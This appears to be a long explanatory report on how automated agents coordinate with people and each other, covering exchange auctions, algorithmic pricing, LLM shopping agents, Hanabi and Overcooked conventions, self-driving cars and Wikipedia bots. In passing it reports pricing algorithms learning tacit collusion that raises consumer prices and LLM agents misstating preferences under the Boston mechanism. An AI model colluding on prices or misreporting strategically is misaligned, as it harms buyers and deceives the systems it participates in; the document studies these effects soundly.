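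Citadel Securities studied the same switch and reached the opposite conclusion. It compared Taiwan with Hong Kong for a year before and after the switch and reported 15% more trading, more than twice as many shares on offer near the current price, and 18% less volatility. But that 18% is the sum of a 5.5% fall in Taiwan and a 12.5% rise in Hong Kong, so most of it depends on the assumption that Taiwan would otherwise have followed Hong Kong. Indriawan and colleagues have stronger evidence on cost. They estimated the spread from the unfilled orders left after each auction, which is closer to what an investor pays than the two-minute price movements Citadel Securities used, and their comparison avoids the worst weeks of the pandemic. The extra shares on offer may still benefit investors with large orders, since Indriawan and colleagues measured only the quantity at the best price, where they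 found a slight decline.

Neither result settles what would happen with auctions every tenth of a second. Taiwan's five-second interval was fifty times longer, so the drawbacks of waiting were larger. Although five seconds is much longer than the timescale on which programs race, it can still be too short for people who trade by hand. Taiwan had shortened its interval in steps between 2013 and 2015, at one point from ten seconds to five. According to *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume* (2024), individual investors became more cautious in trading the shares of large companies after that step, while institutions' share of trading rose.

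Nearly every exchange uses continuous trading, even if it costs investors more. Exchanges have a financial reason to keep it, since they earn fees on volume and races produce a lot of it. Indriawan and colleagues found that trading rose after Taiwan's switch, and they suggest that sniping was a likely reason. An exchange that ended the races would bear much of the cost, while its customers would get the savings. By 2021 only one US exchange operator, Cboe, had permission to run batch auctions, and it planned to run them on one of its smaller exchanges alongside continuous trading.

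### When one seller reprices faster than another

A shop that changes its prices many times a day can answer every price cut by a slower rival before the rival gains much from it, though it cannot snipe the rival. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay show that this can raise prices even without any agreement between the shops.

In this example with invented numbers, two online shops sell similar products. If both sold at cost, each would sell 102 units a day. A shop loses 5 sales for every cent it adds to its own price and gains 4 for every cent its rival adds. If it charges p cents above cost and its rival charges r, its daily profit is p·(102 − 5p + 4r), which is highest when p = (102 + 4r)/10. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 17 cents above cost.

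Now suppose one shop reprices all day while the other sets its price once a week. The fast shop follows the same formula, so it cuts its price by 0.4 cents for every cent the slow shop cuts. Each one-cent cut would win the slow shop 5 sales if the fast shop's price stayed fixed, but the fast shop's response takes back 1.6 of them. Because price cuts now win fewer sales, the slow shop charges more, and the fast shop can then charge more too.

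| | Slow shop's markup | Fast shop's markup | Slow shop's daily profit | Fast shop's daily profit | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 17 cents | 17 cents | $14.45 | $14.45 | 170 |
| One shop reprices faster | 21 cents | 18.6 cents | $14.99 | $17.30 | 164 |
| Both maximise their joint profit | 51 cents | 51 cents | $26.01 | $26.01 | 102 |

The slow shop earns less than its rival but more than it did before, so it has no reason to buy equally fast software, which would return both shops to 17 cents. Brown and MacKay also found that online retailers of allergy medicines that repriced faster charged less for the same products, as the model predicts. That pattern alone cannot prove the mechanism, since fast retailers may simply have lower costs.

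The sellers coordinate better than they could have with equal speeds, and buyers pay higher prices as a result, so this is not a coordination failure for the sellers. Hammond and colleagues would class the result with collusion. But competition law mostly targets agreements, and here each seller is only doing what is best for itself given how quickly the other responds.

### Pricing algorithms in petrol stations and laboratories

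Algorithms can also learn to avoid competing. In a common type of simulation, each seller is a program that tries different prices, records the resulting profit, and gradually repeats whatever was most profitable. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that such programs learn to hold prices above the competitive level without communicating. A program can learn that a price cut brings a brief gain and then a costly response, and stop cutting. Making all sellers equally fast does not prevent this.

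Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied pricing software outside the laboratory, at German petrol stations. The software became widely available there around 2017, and stations must report every price change to a public authority. No public list showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for stations that abruptly changed how they set prices, for example by responding much faster to rivals. Among stations that appeared to have adopted the software, margins rose at those with competitors nearby but not at those without. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it.

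Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, as they should have if the software merely predicted demand better. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but it does not show whether the programs had learned to avoid price cuts or had come with instructions to match the rival. Assad and colleagues also had to infer adoption from changes in pricing, which a station might make for some other reason. A station might also buy software because local conditions had changed. They tried to deal with this second problem by using adoption decisions across a whole brand, which depend less on conditions around any one station.

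Laboratory markets give researchers more control. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Tobias Werner, who also co-wrote the Tsvetkova review, let programs learn in a simulated market and then had people play in the same market. In two-seller markets, prices tended to rise as more sellers used an algorithm. In three-seller markets, algorithms weakened competition when most sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

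Hans-Theo Normann and Martin Sternberg used a much simpler program in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (2023), a version of tit-for-tat that cooperated on high prices as long as the other sellers did. Prices rose significantly when the program replaced one of three human sellers, but did not change significantly in markets with four sellers. The firm that used the program earned less than its human rivals, who could occasionally undercut it and still benefit from the higher prices it helped maintain.

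The right remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is unequal speed, requiring all sellers to change prices at the same times would help. This rule would not stop programs that have learned to punish price cuts, and could make punishment easier by showing them who changed prices and when. The number of sellers seems to matter in both laboratory studies, which is a reason to worry most about small local markets, such as two petrol stations on the same road.

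### Buyers that take the first offer

A marketplace can also come to reward speed when AI agents do the buying, even if no rule mentions it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that Microsoft Research built to study such marketplaces. Each customer had an assistant agent and each business had a service agent, all running on language models. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

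A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating, or a certain job from a building contractor. A purchase counted as useful only if it met every requirement. Its value to the customer was then twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. Markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

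When the assistants received the three best matches for their request, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. But all of them strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 when it was choosing among contractors. It took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

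Taking the first of several equally good offers does not hurt the buyer, so these rates do not measure harm directly. The harm comes when a buyer accepts an early offer while a better one is still on its way. Another experiment suggests that this happens. When the researchers gave assistants 100 search results instead of 3, customers ended up worse off by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues think that early offers from unsuitable businesses partly explain this, but some models also handled longer lists poorly, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

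The effect on sellers could be larger than the effect on any one purchase. If buyers take the first acceptable offer, a business that always answers first has little reason to charge less than the highest price a buyer will accept. Its rivals gain more from faster replies than from better food or lower prices. The simulation contained no human sellers, but a restaurant owner who answers messages between serving customers would almost never be first against agents that reply in seconds.

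The remedy may be as simple as the one for exchanges. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, which would also give the restaurant owner a chance to reply. This might work because the stronger models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of a list of search results, and their bias appeared when offers arrived one after another. The idea is a conjecture, but it is easy to test. It may be less necessary with newer models, since those in the simulation date from 2025 or earlier.

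AI agents can price poorly even in markets where the order of arrival matters less. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models as competing sellers in sealed-bid auctions, where they could not see customers' preferences. Even the best seller earned less than a third of the profit that was possible with hindsight, and the models that won the most customers often did not earn the most. The models that had learned fastest were typically the slowest to adjust after a sudden change in demand.

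Replacing a rule that rewards speed may make AI agents more honest, depending on the new rule. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) covers rules for assigning people to places, such as pupils to schools. Under some of these rules, nobody can gain by misstating their preferences, and language-model agents reported theirs truthfully even more reliably than people do. The Boston mechanism gives priority at each school to pupils who ranked it first, so a pupil who honestly lists a popular school first may also lose a safe second choice. Agents misreported their preferences extensively under this mechanism whenever doing so benefited them.

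## Conventions: unwritten rules that machines do not share

Conventions are rarely announced the way formal rules are. When an exchange changes how it matches orders, it publishes the new rule, and trading firms can rewrite their programs before it takes effect. Nobody can work out a convention from the task itself either, because a different convention would have worked as well. An engineer can calculate a safe following distance from speed and reaction time, but not whether a driver who flashes their headlights means "go ahead" or "I'm coming through". The meaning varies by country, and newcomers have to learn it from local drivers.

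A machine can obey every written rule and do its own part of a task better than any person, yet still fail when it has to do the task with people. Practising alone does not help and can make the problem worse.

### Training with copies

Many of the best game-playing programs learned by self-play, playing huge numbers of games against copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this works for competition but can fail for cooperation. In their competitive example, a program expects a perfect opponent and chooses the move that guarantees it 3 points. If a human opponent makes a mistake, the program gets 7. In their cooperative example, the program expects a perfect partner and chooses a move that will earn the team 8 points if the partner does the right thing, but the human partner does something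 else and the team gets 1.

This can happen even when the partner makes no mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. When the levers are identical, the strangers can only guess, and they match one time in ten.

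Now suppose that one of the levers pays only 0.9. Two strangers who consider each other's position should both pull it, because it is the only one that stands out, and so score 0.9 every time. Self-play never leads to this choice, because two copies that train together can settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 and score a perfect 1.0. But a pair trained separately will probably have settled on a different lever. When agents from different pairs meet, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. The training score cannot be used to predict this failure, because the agents that do worst with strangers score highest with themselves.

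### Overcooked: which way round the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested the problem with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can, for 20 points each. To make one, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and put it in a dish. The researchers compared agents trained by self-play, in a small group with each other, or with a rough model of a human player. They had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used some of these games to build the training model and the rest to build a second model, which stood in for a human partner in simulated tests.

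Sixty people recruited online each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents that had trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers left out 41 games in which people mostly toyed with the agent. With those games included, the lead over self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

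One of the kitchens is a ring. Cooks can walk around it in either direction, but they collide unless both go the same way. For any given part of the job, the self-play agents usually expected one direction and stuck to it, while people had no fixed preference. The agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. The agents trained with the human model could lead or follow, and when carrying onions they tended to take whichever route the person had left free.

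People also learned the agents' habits as they played. In another kitchen, the self-play agents kept taking one path to the serving counter even when someone stood in it, and people learned to stay out of the way. This improves the team's score, but only because the person does all the adapting, so the score alone can greatly understate the failure.

### Hanabi and the other-play remedy

Researchers have studied private conventions most closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A third wrongly played card ends the game. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and can give hints that point out all the cards of one colour or number in the other's hand. Hints are scarce, so good players infer more from each one than its literal meaning.

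Self-play agents also use conventions, but these are their own. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second interpreted the hint as "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called other-play, which makes such codes useless during training. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, since swapping red and blue everywhere leaves the game unchanged. Other-play shuffles the colours separately for each copy of the agent before every training game. If one agent tries to use a yellow hint to mean "play your newest card", its partner may see that hint as green in one game and white in the next. The agents can therefore keep only strategies that still work after the shuffle.

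Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when strategies π₁ and π₂ play together. Self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, these relabellings shuffle the nine levers that score 1, so choosing any one of them averages 1/9. They never move the 0.9 lever, so choosing it averages 0.9, and it is the other-play solution.

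The table combines Hu and colleagues' results with an older rule-based program's scores, which Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) collected in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*.

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score with other AI agents | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | not tested |
| Improved self-play | 24.0 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
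| Other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The studies used different players and decks, so small differences between rows mean little. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that human pairs on a popular Hanabi website average about 17. The improved self-play agent did nearly as well as the other-play agent when each was paired with separately trained versions of itself, but people scored less than 10 with the self-play agent, so success with unfamiliar machines is poor evidence of success with people. The rule-based program, whose designer built in assumptions about how people interpret hints, was mediocre with other machines but did better with people.

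In a small test by Hu and colleagues, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with each of two learned agents. Two people played each deck, one with each agent. The other-play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

Siu and colleagues then asked whether people liked playing with it. Each of 29 participants played three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, although with so few players the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants nevertheless preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and said they understood it better. Three players reached 24 points with the other-play agent, nearly a perfect game, and all three still stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

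Experienced players disliked the other-play agent most. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues point out that other-play assumes a partner who has also trained to play with strangers, while human players often agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards. Experts lose more than beginners when a partner ignores these conventions, because much of their skill lies in using them.

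Other-play also leaves some choices open. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a lever game with two rounds. Two players who happen to match in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan works, and relabelling the levers doesn't rule out either one, but a player who repeats will fail with a partner who switches. People would probably repeat because it seems more natural, but nothing in the rules of the game makes repeating more natural than switching.

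### Agents and human partners in 2025 and 2026

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if an agent had to learn many kitchens instead of one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that varied kitchens are not enough, because several agents trained separately across thousands of randomly generated layouts still formed different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some went clockwise and others counterclockwise, the same split that had caused collisions in 2019.

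Zhang and colleagues turned this into an advantage by keeping the agents as practice partners, including half-trained versions to stand in for less skilled players. They trained a new agent with all of these partners across many kitchens, then had 73 people play with it and five other agents. Participants scored significantly more with the new agent and rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The other five were also trained agents, so the study doesn't show how close the new one comes to a good human partner.

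People's preferences have also shifted. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a Hanabi experiment in which 241 people preferred some learned agents to rule-based ones. The preferred agents were trained with Off-Belief Learning. At the method's first level, an agent infers only what its partner's past actions literally show, and at each higher level it can infer a little more. Like other-play, the method prevents agents from developing private codes, but it does not teach them the codes that people already use.

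*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) offers a way to measure how much players communicate beyond the literal content of hints. Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and ruled out a 1. Counting the cards in view leaves eight possibilities, three of which would fit the stacks. A player using only this information would expect the card to fail five times in eight. If people play such cards and fail much less often, they must have learned something more from their partner's choice of hint.

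In games between people, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than would be expected from the literal information alone. The gap was 16.4 points when people played with AI partners and about zero between simple rule-based programs. The three AI partners were programs from 2017, and they differed widely. People played cards that were about equally risky, judged by the literal information, with all three. But their cards failed 14.4% of the time with the best partner and 34.4% with the one whose hints did not account for how a person would interpret them. Much of the gap therefore depended on the machine's hints, even though people were the ones playing the cards.

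A partner who tends to point at playable cards also produces a gap, so the gap does not measure conventions alone. The games between people came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, and two participants made over half of the human plays in the games with AI. The results may therefore differ for casual players.

Language models have an advantage over self-play agents in such games because they have read some of what people have written about the conventions. But knowing a convention is not enough if the partner does not apply it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a small version of Hanabi. GPT 5.2 held two 1s, a useless duplicate that an earlier hint had marked and a red 1 that the team needed. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1", which pointed at both, and expected GPT 5.2 to play the newly marked card. But GPT 5.2 relied on a convention common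 among human players, that partners only hint at useful cards. It concluded that both cards were safe, played the duplicate and lost the team's only life.

Newer models do much better. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, told language models to write a program that would play well with partners somebody else had made. The models could revise a draft freely but could test it only against itself. In one kitchen of *Overcooked V2*, a harder version of the cooking game that requires the cooks to settle on a convention as they play, ordinary self-play agents averaged 145 points with themselves and −81 with separately trained partners. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 with themselves and 172 with programs it had written in separate sessions. The results were less even in a similar but wider kitchen, where the average for programs by Claude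 Opus 5 dropped from 209 with themselves to 120 with programs from separate sessions.

These agents got the same kind of feedback as the self-play agents that fail. The difference is that the models understood their partner would be a stranger and could reason about what a stranger would find natural. Memory of the game probably does not explain their success, since GPT-6 Astra beat every earlier method even though it could not name any of the six kitchens.

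Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written description of conventions that human Hanabi players use. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, the resulting programs played better than earlier agents. Further training produced the best scores both with this bot and with bots trained on human games. No people took part, and a bot that follows the written conventions perfectly is an easier partner than a person who half remembers them. Even so, the result suggests that when a group can state its conventions, writing them down and giving them to the agent is an easy remedy.

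### Conventions that machines form among themselves

Agents that interact often enough may develop a convention without being given one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, formed groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents and repeatedly paired two at random. Both agents picked a name from a shared list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent interactions and was not told that it belonged to a group.

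The groups still settled on a single name, much as people do in similar experiments. Some names won more often than others, even when agents tested alone showed no preference between them. This can happen if agents with no history choose evenly but are slightly quicker to repeat a success with one name than another, because hundreds of meetings magnify the difference. A developer who tests one agent at a time would miss this bias. A large enough minority of agents that always used a different name could also convert the whole group, and the size needed varied greatly between models.

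The task was far simpler than anything in a real institution, and it gave the agents no conflicting goals. But the result shows that a convention can arise among machines without any operator choosing it. People who join later would then have to learn it.

### Where agents should match and where they should differ

Copies of a model may be able to coordinate without any shared history because they make similar choices. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decision-makers choose similarly because they use the same or similar algorithms. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues tested when this similarity helps and when it hurts.

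Researchers asked 301 people and 16 language models to name a city, a colour, a number and nine other kinds of thing. One group of people simply gave an answer. Another group earned a bonus if their answer matched a randomly chosen person's, and a third group earned one if the two answers differed. The models received equivalent instructions, with another language model in place of the other person. The table gives the percentage of pairs that chose the same answer.

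| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two models, averaged over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models were better than people at matching each other's answers, and their initial similarity was only part of the reason. They gave "1" in about 6% of answers when asked for any number, but in 79% when they had to match, because 1 is an obvious number to coordinate on.

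The models did worse than people when they had to choose different answers from each other. This should be easier than matching, since a player who picks at random from n answers avoids the other's choice with probability (n−1)/n, whatever the other does. With the letters of the alphabet, that is 96%. The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the task, and most of it was about choosing something obscure. But two copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way tend to find the same one.

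Randomness helps copies of a model give different answers. When the researchers had each model list 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies chose the same answer only 12% of the time. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, also made them better at differing but worse at matching. An operator could avoid this trade-off by using an ordinary random-number generator to make the choice only in tasks where agents should differ, but someone would have to recognise those tasks first.

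Ballestero and colleagues model two firms that use AI to screen the same job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If one firm's software reads CVs and the other's reads letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both programs read the same documents, they make the same mistakes and the figure falls to 69%. Neither firm can detect this from its own software's accuracy, which is the same in both cases.

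The models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle randomness better. The experiment also paired people with people and models with models. Each group could agree strongly among themselves but settle on a different answer from the other group. Telling the models that the other player was a person barely changed how often they agreed with their own copies, so they may not adjust their choices much for human partners.

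### How people misread a hesitant car

Traffic law sets who has priority at a crossing, but road users often negotiate it. A driver slows early to let someone go first, and a cyclist keeps pedalling to show they intend to take their turn. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting Problem*, used videos people had posted online to study how Waymo and Tesla self-driving cars handle these exchanges. The cars sometimes failed to give way, and sometimes failed to go when someone gave way to them.

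In one video, a family waits at the side of a road as a self-driving car approaches. The misunderstanding develops as follows.

1. The car slows down. To the family, this looks like an offer to let them cross.
2. They hesitate, and the father waves the car on. A human driver would now either go or wave back.
3. The car does neither. It stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds.
4. The family takes the long stop as a decision to wait for them, and they step into the road.
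5. The car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger calls out an apology and explains that the car is driving itself.

Each step makes sense separately, but a car that has stopped because its software is uncertain looks exactly like one that has stopped to be polite. Among human drivers, politeness is usually the right explanation, so people rely on it. An uncertain human driver would probably show it with a glance or a gesture, while a car has to show it in how it moves, which engineers can design for.

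The videos show how such a failure happens but not how often, because people tend to post the strange moments of a ride. The software has also changed a great deal since 2023.

### Dead traffic lights and a closed freeway

A hesitation that delays one car by a few seconds can block traffic across a city if hundreds of cars hesitate at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

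In a blog post a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars follow the written rule and treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But when a car's software was uncertain, it sometimes sent a request for staff to confirm its choice before moving. During the power cut there were so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars stood waiting for a reply.

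A backlog can form suddenly once requests exceed what staff can handle. Suppose, for illustration, that staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If cars send 30 a minute, each gets a reply almost at once. If they send 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. Human drivers were also unsure at the dead lights, but each could resolve this with the people at the same junction. Waymo's cars run the same software, so the same uncertainty arose in all of them at the same time, and they all sent requests to the same staff. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

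Waymo's driverless cars made the opposite error on freeways. California barred them from its freeways on 11 November 2026 after several had driven into a section closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most drivers know to stay behind a row of slow patrol cars, even without a sign. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

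### Why a safe car can still be a poor partner

The same company, Waymo, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). The analysis is the company's own, but over that distance, so large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

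The power cut and the freeway incidents do not contradict that figure, because it measures injuries. If a car stands at a dead traffic light for ten minutes and holds up 30 people, they lose five hours in total, but nobody is hurt and the injury rate stays the same. The rate would also leave out the family that jumped back onto the pavement.

Safety and smooth coordination can conflict. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will hit fewer people, and its owner gets credit for that, but it delays everyone behind it. In other cases better coordination also improves safety, since a driver who misjudges what a car is about to do may run into it. A regulator that looks only at crashes cannot tell whether a company has made its cars better at dealing with other road users or just made them hold up traffic more. It would also need to know how long the cars block traffic and how often other people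 have to move out of their way.

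## Wikipedia: bots that encode the same rules differently

Injury figures understate coordination failures on the road, but the most obvious measure on Wikipedia overstates them because it counts much routine cooperation between bots as conflict. Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, so researchers can look up each time one bot undid another's work and find out why.

Bots make up a tiny share of Wikipedia's editors but do much of its upkeep. In 2014 they made about 15% of all edits across the language editions. They fix links, correct spelling, remove vandalism and carry out decisions editors have reached in discussion. Most of their instructions are Wikipedia's own rules, which volunteers have turned into code. Two volunteers can code the same rule differently, and two bots that correctly apply different rules can still undo each other's work.

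### How a bot gets permission to edit

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages by hand, but a bot needs approval. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes the procedure on the English edition. A bot's operator applies to the Bot Approvals Group, a volunteer committee that includes programmers and other editors. Each application covers one well-defined task, and any editor can object to it. Dozens of other language editions have similar procedures, and a stricter one covers small editions that have none of their own.

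An approved bot works through its own account, usually marked as a bot account. The operator must make the bot explain each edit in a short summary. The operator must also respond to complaints, or the group can withdraw approval. If a bot malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task, any administrator can block it. The English edition had about 1,250 administrators when Geiger and Halfaker wrote.

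The policy also limits speed. Bots usually have to wait ten seconds between edits, or five if they remove vandalism, which is more urgent. A faulty bot that followed the ten-second rule could make only 270 edits in the 45 minutes Knight Capital needed to stop its router, and editors could then restore the earlier version of each page.

The rules cannot guarantee that someone is watching the bots. By default, lists of recent changes leave out edits from accounts marked as bots, which makes human edits easier to follow but may also let a fault last longer if it does no visible damage.

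### Ten years of reverts

A revert restores an earlier version of a page, undoing someone else's edit. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) analysed reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. Over those ten years, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with an average of 3 among people. Bots averaged 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese edition.

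Successive reverts between two people typically came about two minutes, a day or a year apart, while those between two bots typically came a month apart. Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other about equally often, and some of these exchanges lasted for years. The share of bot pairs with reverts in both directions did not fall over the decade, which suggested that operators had not become quicker at noticing conflicts. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the likely cause was that volunteers ran their own bots "without a formal mechanism for coordination with other bot owners".

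The press reported this as a war between bots, and one such story is now in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. But Tsvetkova and colleagues noted that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and that bots had more reverts only because they edited much more. The difference between German and Portuguese bots also disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much each group edited. Most of the apparent disagreement came from bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers believed it had ended by the time they published, because a shared database took over those links in 2013.

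### What the bots were doing

Geiger and Halfaker had each taken part in Wikipedia for more than ten years, and the reported scale of conflict surprised them. They collected their own data from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, which included 561,936 reverts between bots in articles. They read individual cases, looked for recurring types of work and used the bots' edit summaries to sort the remaining cases. They checked the sorting by examining random samples of what the edits actually changed.

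The table shows what they found in English Wikipedia's articles.

| What the reverting bot was doing | Share of reverts between bots |
|---|---|
| Updating or removing links between language editions | 49.4% |
| Fixing double redirects | 45.2% |
| Other upkeep, such as categories and notices | 2.6% |
| Taking part in a known conflict | 1.4% |
| Something unclear, with "revert" in the summary | 0.4% |
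| Not classified | 1.1% |

A redirect sends readers to an article with a different title, and a double redirect sends them to another redirect. News reports on the 2017 study presented Xqbot and DarknessBot, two bots that fix double redirects, as opponents. Geiger and Halfaker traced what had happened on one page.

1. In July 2008 an editor renamed the article "Japan-United States relations", replacing the hyphen with a longer dash. The old title became a redirect to the new one.
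2. In February 2009 another editor added spaces around the dash. The old title now led to a redirect, so within five hours Xqbot changed it to point straight to the article.
3. Seven months later a third editor removed the spaces. DarknessBot found the new double redirect and pointed the old title back to where it had led in 2008.

DarknessBot's edit restored the page exactly as it had been before Xqbot changed it, so any program that searches for reverts will count it as one. But both bots used the same published code for the same purpose, and either could have made both edits. Any disagreement was between people over the spaces around a dash.

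Links between language editions produced reverts in the same way, but many more at a time. Until 2013, each article contained its own list of links to the same article in other languages. An article that existed in 50 languages needed 50 × 49 = 2,450 links. If editors renamed one version, bots had to update the other 49 pages, and if the editors later restored the old name, bots had to change all 49 back. If a different bot made the second set of changes, a single human decision could produce 49 reverts between bots.

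Wikidata, the shared database, replaced these lists with one list for all the editions, so a new title needs only one change. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot removed the old lists from English Wikipedia, and in 20 days it reverted 146,614 edits by other bots. Addbot's operator had described the plan publicly, and the approval groups of many language editions had agreed to it. Counting every revert as a conflict would therefore wrongly make this the largest bot war on record.

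Geiger and Halfaker give two estimates of the share of reverts that were real conflict. The cautious estimate includes every revert in the seven editions that they had identified as conflict, could not classify, or found described as a "revert" in its summary. The total was 3.5%, so Geiger and Halfaker put the maximum at 4%. The other estimate includes only reverts where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on the same page, within 180 days of the original edit. There were 3,007 of these, or about 0.5%.

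### Why the studies reached opposite conclusions

The studies drew on much of the same editing history, but they grouped the reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker also looked at what each pair did on a single page. Suppose people rename 100 articles and later rename them all back. On 50 of them, bot X fixes the redirects after the first rename and bot Y after the second, and on the other 50 the order is reversed. Each bot has now reverted the other 50 times, perhaps over several years. This looks like a long, evenly matched fight when the reverts are grouped by pair, but grouping them by page as well shows one revert on each of 100 pages, with no revert in response.

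Most of the real data fit the second description. In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone did not revert back on that page. Half of the reverts undid edits at least 62 days old.

Reverts are better evidence of conflict between people than between bots. In the earlier *Dynamics of Disagreement*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and Yasseri (2016) compared the timing of 4.7 million reverts with the timing expected if each editor's actions came in random order within the day. In most editions, people who had just been reverted did the same to the person who reverted them, more often and faster than chance would explain. The researchers acknowledged that a single revert need not be hostile, but a quick revert in return suggests that someone noticed the first one and minded it. A bot that fixes redirects responds only to the state of the page, regardless of who left it that way.

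Geiger and Halfaker have the better evidence on conflict, because they checked what the edits did. Their method still has weaknesses. An edit summary describes what the operator meant the bot to do, which may differ from what it did. They knew the English edition of Wikipedia best, so they may have missed conflicts in other editions. Halfaker also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, although the pair published their code and data so that others could check the result.

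Tsvetkova and colleagues were still right that the bots' activity was inefficient, because keeping thousands of copies of the same links consistent took redundant work even if no bots were fighting. Wikidata improved on this by removing the duplicate lists, so the bots no longer had to agree on what the links should be.

### Three real conflicts

The longest-running conflict was over a detail that readers could not see. A link on Wikipedia can contain both the title of the target page and the text to display. If the two are identical, the second is unnecessary. Mathbot, which kept alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, always wrote both. FrescoBot, which tidied up links, removed the repetition every month or two, and Mathbot put it back at its next daily update. The conflict lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and involved 41 reverts. Mathbot's operator fixed the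 problem once someone raised it on a discussion page.

Wikipedia's three-revert rule would not have caught these two bots. It forbids an editor to make more than three reverts on the same page within 24 hours, which suits people because their disputes tend to escalate quickly. The two bots together averaged fewer than one and a half reverts a month, and neither would ever have stopped to ask the other's operator about the reverts.

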